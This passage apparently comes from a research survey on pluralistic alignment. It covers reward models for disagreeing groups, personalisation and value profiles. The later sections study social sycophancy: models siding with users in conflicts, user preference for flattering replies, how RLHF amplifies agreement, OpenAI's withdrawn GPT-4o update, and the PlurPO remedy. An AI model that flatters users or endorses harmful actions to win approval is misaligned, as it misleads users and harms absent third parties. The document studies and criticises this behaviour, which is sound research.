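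Group A appears to lose nothing under MaxMin-RLHF, but the evaluation used only 50 prompts, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the separate rewards to groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the pooled reward for equal groups. Group B gains about 4 points in that comparison, rather than 12. The sorting procedure placed every simulated person correctly by its fourth round when the groups were equal, but this doesn't show that it would find a group making up one annotator in eleven.

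A majority must lose something when the groups' wishes conflict. Suppose 90 people value one answer at 10 and another at 6, while 10 people value the first at 0 and the second at 5. MaxMin-RLHF picks the second answer, so the 90 people lose 4 points each and the 10 people gain 5 each. Some would call that fair protection for a minority, while others would say it lets a small group dictate to everyone else.

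Preference comparisons alone also can't identify the worst-off group, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged. If group A's average reward is 1.2 and group B's is 0.8, the algorithm trains for B. Adding 1 to all of B's scores makes it train for A, although nobody's preferences have changed. The developer has to choose a common scale before comparing the groups, and must also guess how many groups there are. Someone who agrees with one group about honesty and another about privacy may fit neither.

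### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer who doesn't know which groups exist can still try to detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it gives answer $y$ an average $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and predicts choices by

$$P(y\succ z)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right),$$

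where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. In both, the spread stands for differences between the people or the standards behind the labels, so it needn't shrink as the developer collects more data.

The developer can then avoid divisive answers by ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. Suppose a blunt message to Clare has an average score of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, while a gentle one has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The blunt message's 1st-percentile score is about −1, compared with 2.7 for the gentle message, so a cautious developer would choose the gentle one despite its lower average.

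Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of them and the more harmless answer in the other half. The reward model had no information about which standard applied to which comparison. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

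| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
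| List of scores, ranked by lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture. In the version that gives each answer an average score and a spread, the answer's text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the labels concerned only helpfulness, 77% when they concerned only harmlessness, and 53% when the researchers combined them. Detecting disagreement didn't by itself make the reward safer. Both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the single-score model did until the researchers ranked answers by the low end of each answer's score range.

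The test covered only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave. It also used a conflict between two sets of instructions, one of which should clearly take priority when somebody asks for dangerous help. In a moral dispute, ranking answers by their lowest scores is a way of resolving the disagreement, and it favours answers that few people hate over answers that many people love.

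Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later pointed out, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The size of a learned spread therefore has no fixed meaning, although doubling doesn't affect which answer ranks first when answers are compared by their lowest scores. In their experiments, the version with an average and a spread was about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With a three-billion-parameter model, it scored 73.2% on a standard benchmark after training on one dataset, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, and 78.7% against 79.4% after training on another.

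Fang and colleagues repair this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are set at 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one, its quality score must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. The repaired models scored between 78% and 84% on the same benchmark. But the extra labels came from another reward model or from language models used as judges, so some of the improvement may come from copying those models' ratings. A standard deviation that depends on AI labels may also be a poor measure of how much people disagree.

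### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

Disagreements among real annotators are less clear-cut than those between two simulated groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They rated the replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. An unfiltered model wrote the replies so that some would be offensive. Although each reply had only about three raters, they disagreed in 85% of cases. By the study's estimates, men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

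Ali and colleagues then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different people's ratings, with equal amounts of data from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the models. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These effects were statistically significant but small.

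Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A separate reward for conservatives or for women would therefore still assume that values are homogeneous within each group.

The way the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
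|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that majority voting discards it. Some of the contrast may come from the amount of data. Raters gave 5,475 ratings of toxicity but agreed completely on only about 15% of the 1,761 replies, or roughly 260. The amount of data is less able to explain the result for averages, since averaging also leaves one label per reply but did nearly as well as keeping every rating. That result supports using a better pooled label as much as it supports using separate rewards.

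A finer rating scale helped too. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, against 0.198 for the same ratings reduced to agree or disagree.

The training method made a large difference when the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and rewards those that score above the batch average, reduced it by 0.020. DPO trained on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding emotional awareness to the target made the reduction smaller.

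Ali and colleagues treat lower toxicity as better throughout, and use GPT-4o-mini to judge it. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the raters disagreed about what was toxic. The experiments can show which labels move a model towards GPT-4o-mini's standard, but not which labels would best serve people with a different standard.

### Working out a value in conversation

If groups are too coarse, a developer can fit a reward model to one person. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, start from the idea that people often don't know what they want until they have thought about examples. In their system, a person names a value, such as respect, and explains whether an agent's behaviour shows it in a few varied cases. A language model then guesses which features matter to her and suggests others. She can accept or reject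 the suggestions and reconsider her earlier answers.

An earlier paper on the system, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives the example of an agent picking apples near its neighbours' orchards. The system might infer that respect means staying in one's own orchard, then ask whether it also matters if the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples. It then asks about cases where it is still unsure. The reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and judges whether new behaviour fits the person's definition.

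In the main experiment, 21 people from a Canadian university used the system for the apple game and then labelled 50 further cases. The researchers identified 12 features that participants used to judge respect, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. The reflective system predicted a person's labels with 68% accuracy (adjusted so that guessing scores 50%), compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. A small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels also reached 59%. The same kind of network trained on everyone's labels reached only 48%, despite having 21 times as much data.

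Pooling worked much better when people agreed more. In a follow-up, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The pooled network reached 77%, almost level with the individual networks at 79%. With pictures as input, which are harder to learn from, the pooled network reached 77% and the individual ones only 67%. The dialogue system reached 65%, ahead of the 53% for its version without reflection but well behind the networks that had more labels. A separate reward for each person is therefore worthwhile mainly when people differ a lot on the question and the developer can learn enough about each of them.

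The system's suggestions in the dialogues also led several participants to revise their idea of respect. This may be what reflection is for, but a system that proposes what someone might value can also steer them. The revisions also complicate the measurement, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If a suggestion changed someone's labels, the reflective system had an advantage in predicting them, since it had read the conversation that produced the change.

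### Shared directions from anonymous feedback

Conversations in the apple experiment averaged sixteen minutes, which is a lot to ask of every user. Each user can provide less input if the system first learns from other people how preferences tend to vary. Freedman's jury did this with shared scoring functions and personal weights, but it required labels linked to individual annotators. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to find the shared dimensions of preference without records of who gave which label.

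Their system turns each recorded piece of behaviour $\tau$ into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$. For every comparison, it subtracts the loser's numbers from the winner's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and keeps a small set of directions $w_1,\dots,w_d$, including the opposite of each one. In a driving task, a direction might correspond to speed and its opposite to slowness.

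A new user answers some comparisons of her own. Each direction receives a weight according to how well it predicts her answers:

$$k_i\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\text{average of }\log\sigma\big(w_i\cdot(\phi(\tau^+)-\phi(\tau^-))\big)\Big).$$

Here $\tau^+$ is the behaviour she preferred and $\tau^-$ is the one she rejected. Her personal reward for a new behaviour $\tau$ is $\sum_i k_i\,w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)$, and the developer trains a policy to maximise this reward.

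Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robot tasks, with simulated users who each had one objective. In a kitchen task, one user wanted the robot to open the microwave and another wanted it to move the kettle. The table compares a pooled reward with the anonymous method and with a version that used each labeler's identity.

| Kitchen tasks | Accuracy: pooled | Accuracy: anonymous | Accuracy: identities known | Success: pooled | Success: anonymous | Success: identities known |
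|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 53% | 83% | 84% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 55% | 72% | 78% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

The anonymous method predicted users' choices far better than the pooled reward, but the robots it trained were hardly more successful. With two tasks, a reward that correctly predicted about 90% of comparisons produced a robot that did what its user wanted a third of the time. Results varied so much between runs that even the small gain over the pooled reward is uncertain. The anonymous method did better in a task where a robot arm had to reach one of several targets, with an average reward of 28.6 against 16.7 for the pooled reward. Experiments that measure only how well a reward predicts choices, including the one on respect, may therefore overstate the benefit to users.

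The developer must still choose the number of directions in advance, much as MaxMin-RLHF needs the number of groups. Letting a user mix the directions freely is less restrictive than assigning her to one group. But simulated users who each want one thing are unusually easy to describe, and Kalra and colleagues didn't test the method on language.

### Writing for a value profile

A developer can also ask people about their values directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-question survey that measures how much weight a person gives to each of 19 values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. From 959 Americans who completed it, they selected 152 with especially varied profiles. A language model wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also found such conflicts in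 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

Only some of a person's values bear on any one question. The system rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies this by how far the user ranks the value above or below her average. It then instructs the model to emphasise the two values with the highest products and to play down relevant values that the user ranks low. Suppose caring is fully relevant to a question and achievement is half relevant. A user who ranks caring 0.6 above her average and achievement 1.0 above it gets products of 0.6 and 0.5, so caring comes first even though achievement matters more to her in general.

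Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined this prompt with two ways of changing the model. One adds a learned pattern for each value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The other uses DPO to train a small add-on (an adapter) for each value. They tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used language models to rate which values each reply expressed and the quality of its reasoning. The match in the table is the rank correlation between the values expressed in the replies and the user's own.

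| What the model received | Match with user's values | Reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and internal steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and trained adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Telling the model about a user's demographic group was almost useless. This is a practical reason, in addition to the moral one, to avoid stereotypes about what a woman or a conservative would value.

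The method worked least well for people who put achievement, power or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that earlier alignment training makes caring and caution easier for models to express. If so, a pooled model's default values partly persist under personalisation, and users furthest from those defaults benefit least.

Human readers noticed a smaller change than these correlations might suggest. They rated how strongly replies expressed the two selected values on a scale from 1 to 6, giving an average of 4.62 to replies written with those values in the prompt and 4.44 to ordinary replies. They didn't rate how strongly replies from the stronger methods expressed the values. In a separate check, people rated the reasoning in replies written with adapters 3.88, compared with 4.10 for ordinary replies. The AI judge was more critical of the reasoning in the adapter replies.

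Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether a reply matched a profile, not whether the user found it helpful. A person who ranks achievement highly may still want advice that questions her ambition. The method also treats values as stable across situations, so it drops the assumption that values are homogeneous but keeps a version of the assumption that they are static.

### For and against personalisation

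The best argument for personalisation concerns questions about a person's own life. If a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a risky one, and the decision affects nobody else, other people's tolerance for risk seems a poor guide. A model trained on a pooled reward would still rely on it, unless the user had described her own outlook in the prompt.

One obstacle is how little data each person can supply. Researchers often test personalised rewards on summaries of Reddit posts, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) does so with 100 or 150 comparisons for each known user and 50 for each new one. It also uses PRISM, where each person has only a few conversations. Suppose a developer tries to learn which way each user leans on 19 values by asking five questions about each value, or 95 in total. If a user's answers match their real preference 80% of the time, the majority of the five answers will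 be wrong about any one value in 6% of cases. The developer would then get at least one value wrong for 68% of users.

Personalised answers are also hard to evaluate. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict people's ratings of such answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3. The raters agreed only moderately, which suggests that the user should be the judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) avoids general ratings by pairing an answer that follows one user's criteria with an answer that violates them. Scores on this test predict the results of later training better than scores on earlier benchmarks do, but the test requires a list of what the user wants, and that is the difficult part to learn.

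Personalisation could also make flattery worse. When one reward combines many people's judgements, a single user's taste for praise has little effect, but a reward fitted only to her approval can reflect exactly which praise she likes. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up clicks in 2025 shows that approval can be a bad guide even when it is combined across users. Measuring how well a model predicts a user's choices or matches her values wouldn't reveal this problem, since a flattering reply may score well on both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that someone could use a value profile to write messages that persuade a particular person, and they say companies should collect profiles only with consent that users can withdraw.

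Nearly all the language models in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers constructed most of the disagreements and often simulated the annotators. Larger models may need less training to adapt. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave the selected values to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, the prompt alone raised the match with users' values from 0.06 to 0.35. Real disagreements could be harder to handle than constructed ones, because people seldom divide into two clear groups or care about a single objective.

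Even with more data and a perfect reward model for each sister, the developer would need a rule for combining Ruth's ratings with Clare's when the two must share one reply. MaxMin-RLHF would treat the sisters as two groups and favour the worse-off, which would select the gentler draft. Blair and colleagues leave how to combine individual rewards to future work, and a system that writes from one value profile cannot use a second. The developer could add simulated ratings from Clare's side to the training data, but would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

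## Experiments on advice to one side of a conflict

When Ruth asks a chatbot whether she is treating her sister Clare fairly, she can rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but Clare can't, even though what Ruth does next affects her. Their ratings as sender and recipient were invented, but a real developer who trains on users' reactions also gets feedback from only one party to each conflict. If users like advice that takes their side, training could reward a model for giving it, and the reward model would get no data on the other party's objections.

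Several experiments show that models take the user's side and that users like it. The evidence that human ratings cause this behaviour is weaker.

### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's actions and self-image more than other people would. This differs from agreeing with a false statement, because a reply can contradict the user's words and still tell her what she hoped to hear. For example, someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may get the reply "You did what's right for you".

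They gave 11 models three kinds of prompt and used another language model to classify the replies.

| Prompts | Number | People affirmed the user | Models affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

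In the headline finding, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure matches the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), with the missing human figure counted as zero. The preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported 50%.

The human figure for Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts in which readers had blamed the poster. An individual reader would sometimes have been more lenient, but the result held up when the researchers used crowd workers' judgements instead. The human advice in the first row came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, so it probably reflects American norms.

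The percentages also exclude the majority of replies, which took no explicit side. For the typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements received a reply that clearly approved or disapproved, so the 47% means that models openly endorsed about one harmful statement in ten. Most of the other replies avoided the question, and a user might still read that as approval.

### When both sides tell the story

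A model may disagree with Reddit's verdicts because it flatters the user or because it applies different standards of behavior. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test to separate the two. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose narrators Reddit readers had judged not at fault and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked models for a verdict on each version and counted how often a model judged both narrators not at fault.

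In the first version of one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the second, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. A model that favors parental authority should clear the mother and blame the daughter, and a model with the opposite view should do the reverse. Both would pass, because the test doesn't require models to match Reddit readers' verdict. GPT-4o failed by clearing both people. On average, the 11 models cleared both people 48% of the time.

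In a small audit, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 66% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 and 49% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering.

A more basic objection to the test is that each narrator leaves out facts that would count against her, so a fair judge who heard only one account might clear whoever was speaking. The best reply would often be that the answer depends on the other side's story, but the main version of the test allowed only two verdicts, guilty or not guilty. A high score therefore shows that the verdict depends on who is asking. It doesn't show whether the model tailors its verdict to please the user or relies too heavily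 on her account, though the result for the absent party is much the same either way.

### What one-sided advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The preprint had reported two, with 1,604 people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dilemma in which Reddit readers had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the narrator's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The endorsing model sided with users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

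The table compares people who received endorsement with people who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

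The 10% drop in the live chats was about half a point on a seven-point scale. This is probably the better estimate of the effect in ordinary use, because people were discussing their own quarrels and could draw on what they knew as well as on the AI's reply. Neither the tone of the reply nor who people were told had written it significantly changed these effects, so labelling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to protect anyone from them.

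Willingness to repair a relationship is only an intention, and the researchers didn't follow the quarrels to see how they ended. They did analyse letters participants wrote to the other person. Of those who received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

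Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the source of those replies. They gave these ratings after the replies had made them surer they were right, so the replies had helped shape the standard by which participants judged them. Carroll and colleagues' formal model describes this problem.

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people less willing to make amends and how much came from criticism making them more willing.

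Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with one instructed to set out several perspectives impartially. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Criticism may therefore account for much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. Alternatively, people may have taken the impartial AI's replies as support.

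Longer use had some small effects. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an assigned AI every other day for three weeks or use no AI. Afterward, those with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the impartial one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

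In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, an impartial and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. That is well above the third expected by chance, but a developer who gave everyone the most popular style would be ignoring the preferences of the other 45%.

### Whether human ratings are the cause

If people rate flattering replies higher, RLHF seems likely to produce flattering models. This requires the preference to appear in the training data, where annotators compare answers that differ in many ways at once.

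*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *ELEPHANT*, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. But they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, and accepting that framing matters more for the absent party than a sympathetic tone does.

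Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked a much larger sample and asked whether agreement was justified. They used a language model to judge 41,783 examples in which the user had made a claim, grading whether the claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In the table below, a gap of +10 means that the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer 10 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable.

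| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or personal claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference is also for agreeing with claims that deserve agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators generally like flattery and so teach it to models.

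However, their results are less reassuring about quarrels. In every dataset, the gap is larger for contested moral or personal claims, such as "my sister owes half", than it is overall. The largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions. That figure may come from only slightly more than 100 examples, since the researchers reported every category above that number. The margin of error would then be well over 10 points.

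A small preference in the data can become a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its other answers, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues it. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

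$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Training increases agreement with the false belief when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$ and reduces it when $m_0$ exceeds $m_1$. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, $p$ is close to 0 and training changes little.

The calculation that turned a 60–40 split into 98–2 in the case of the two sisters also applies here. Leaving out ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Anthropic's comparisons. If a model starts by agreeing half the time, and its agreeing and disagreeing answers differ in no other way, training on those choices with $\beta=10$ makes it agree 97% of the time. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives 73%. Real answers differ in other ways, and if training also rewards accuracy, that reward can outweigh the preference for agreement.

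Shapira and colleagues also tested some publicly available reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, where the corrections had the higher average score.

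They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistakes. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the human labels they examined, so they can't say how much sycophancy those labels would produce. They did find two other sources of sycophancy, one of which is AI feedback. When they asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, some of the instructions rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

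The researchers trained a small Llama model on instructions for 20 values selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions promoted a value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. Replacing human annotators with an AI judge can therefore bring the same problem back.

The other source is personalisation. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the models, so sycophancy is avoidable in chatbots.

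People who rate advice about their own quarrels tend to favour answers that take their side, and preference training can magnify that tendency. The other party's rating could correct it, but developers don't collect one. Annotators don't prefer flattery in general, and preference training doesn't have to produce it, so these findings support a narrower criticism of RLHF than the usual one.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

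User ratings can mislead a company. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after adding a reward based on such ratings. On 2 May, it wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the model's shift towards flattery. OpenAI still considered the feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

Positive signals from users also led OpenAI to release the update. The small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It later called the decision to release "the wrong call". By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night before it started withdrawing the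 update.

The company that trained the model admitted this, which is strong evidence that user ratings can reward flattery. But the update combined several changes, including to memory and to the freshness of the training data, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison isolating the effect of the clicks. Since the main reward signal had previously limited flattery, the problem was how the company combined its rewards, not rewards as such.

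In its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI also conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a wider choice of personalities. The wider choice addresses differences between users, but it doesn't help the people they are in conflict with. It could even leave those people worse off, since most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic AI.

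### Giving the other people a veto

A more direct remedy is to bring the absent party's view into the training data. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, do this with simulated people. Their method, PlurPO, has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the user's situation affects and keeps the three most relevant. When a busy researcher asks whether an AI can write her conference reviews, it picks the papers' authors, the official in charge of the reviews and her partner.
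2. The model being trained drafts ten answers. To make them varied, it writes some as itself, some from the viewpoint of the people on the list, and some in reply to a version of the story retold from another person's perspective.
3. The frozen copy classifies each answer as endorsing the user or pushing back, then guesses whether each of the three people, and the user, would veto it.
4. The developer pairs answers that nobody vetoed with answers that somebody vetoed, and trains the model to favour the ones without a veto.

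The training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer without a veto, $|y^+|$ is its length and $y^-$ is the vetoed answer. The first term is the standard DPO loss, which falls as the model raises the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$. (In this formula, a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point.) The second term directly rewards making $y^+$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

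Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PlurPO on four families of small models, training a separate version for each test.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from people's rate of endorsing the user, in general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a Reddit poster whom readers had blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both narrators of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

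Simpler remedies were less effective. Telling the model to be critical or not to be sycophantic only partly helped, and a model trained to stay neutral still accepted the user's assumptions. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, the neutral model told him that his feelings were valid, while the PlurPO model called the cheating a betrayal of trust.

A model that blamed everyone would score well on the last three tests, so the researchers also measured excessive criticism. On the two-narrator test, the main PlurPO model blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both. If each rate is near 27%, the model still fails to choose a side in about half of the conflicts. On single Reddit posts, it blamed innocent posters more often than the alternatives did, but it had the best score when both kinds of error counted.

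How critical the model becomes depends on $\alpha$ and the amount of training, not on the vetoes. In tuning runs with the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the trained model endorsed the user in 80% of its explicit verdicts on general advice with $\alpha=0$, 57% with $\alpha=0.5$ and 33% with $\alpha=0.8$, compared with 53% for people. The researchers chose 0.5 partly because it came close to the human figure. PlurPO needs no human labels for the answers it trains on, but the researchers still used human judgements to help decide how much criticism was enough. Extra rounds of training made the model steadily more critical, so a developer could easily make it too critical.

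As a side effect, the training also made the model sometimes reply as one of the people in the story and describe its own hurt feelings. It did this in 27% of its replies to statements of harmful intent, and a further round of training reduced the rate to 5%.

PlurPO is relevant to the criticism of RLHF because it keeps most of the usual method. It still trains one model for all users on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it changes whose objections decide which answer is preferred. That change was enough to reduce sycophancy substantially. Researchers have proposed a similar standard for political questions, where a good answer is one that opposing groups can both accept.

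The veto is still a debatable way to combine people's views because, like the rule that used the lower of the sisters' two ratings, it lets one unreasonable person block an answer. If every draft offends somebody, the method produces no training pair, so the model may learn least from the most bitter conflicts.

The simulated people are also only the model's guesses, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn may reflect stereotypes or cultural bias. A model simulating Clare would have no information about her beyond what Ruth had written. Two of the four tests depend on the verdicts of Reddit users, whose ideas about what relatives or partners owe one another are not universal. The researchers did not ask any real person affected by a conflict to judge the answers.

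## Experiments with groups who disagree

PlurPO's vetoes come from a model's predictions of what the other people in a dispute would object to. Several teams have instead asked people on both sides of a dispute to judge the same AI-written text. Others have put an AI mediator between people who disagree and recorded whether they moved closer to agreement.

### One answer for two political camps

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers about 20 issues that divide the country, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They published the ratings as the PARETO dataset. They chose disputes about values rather than facts, so they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing.

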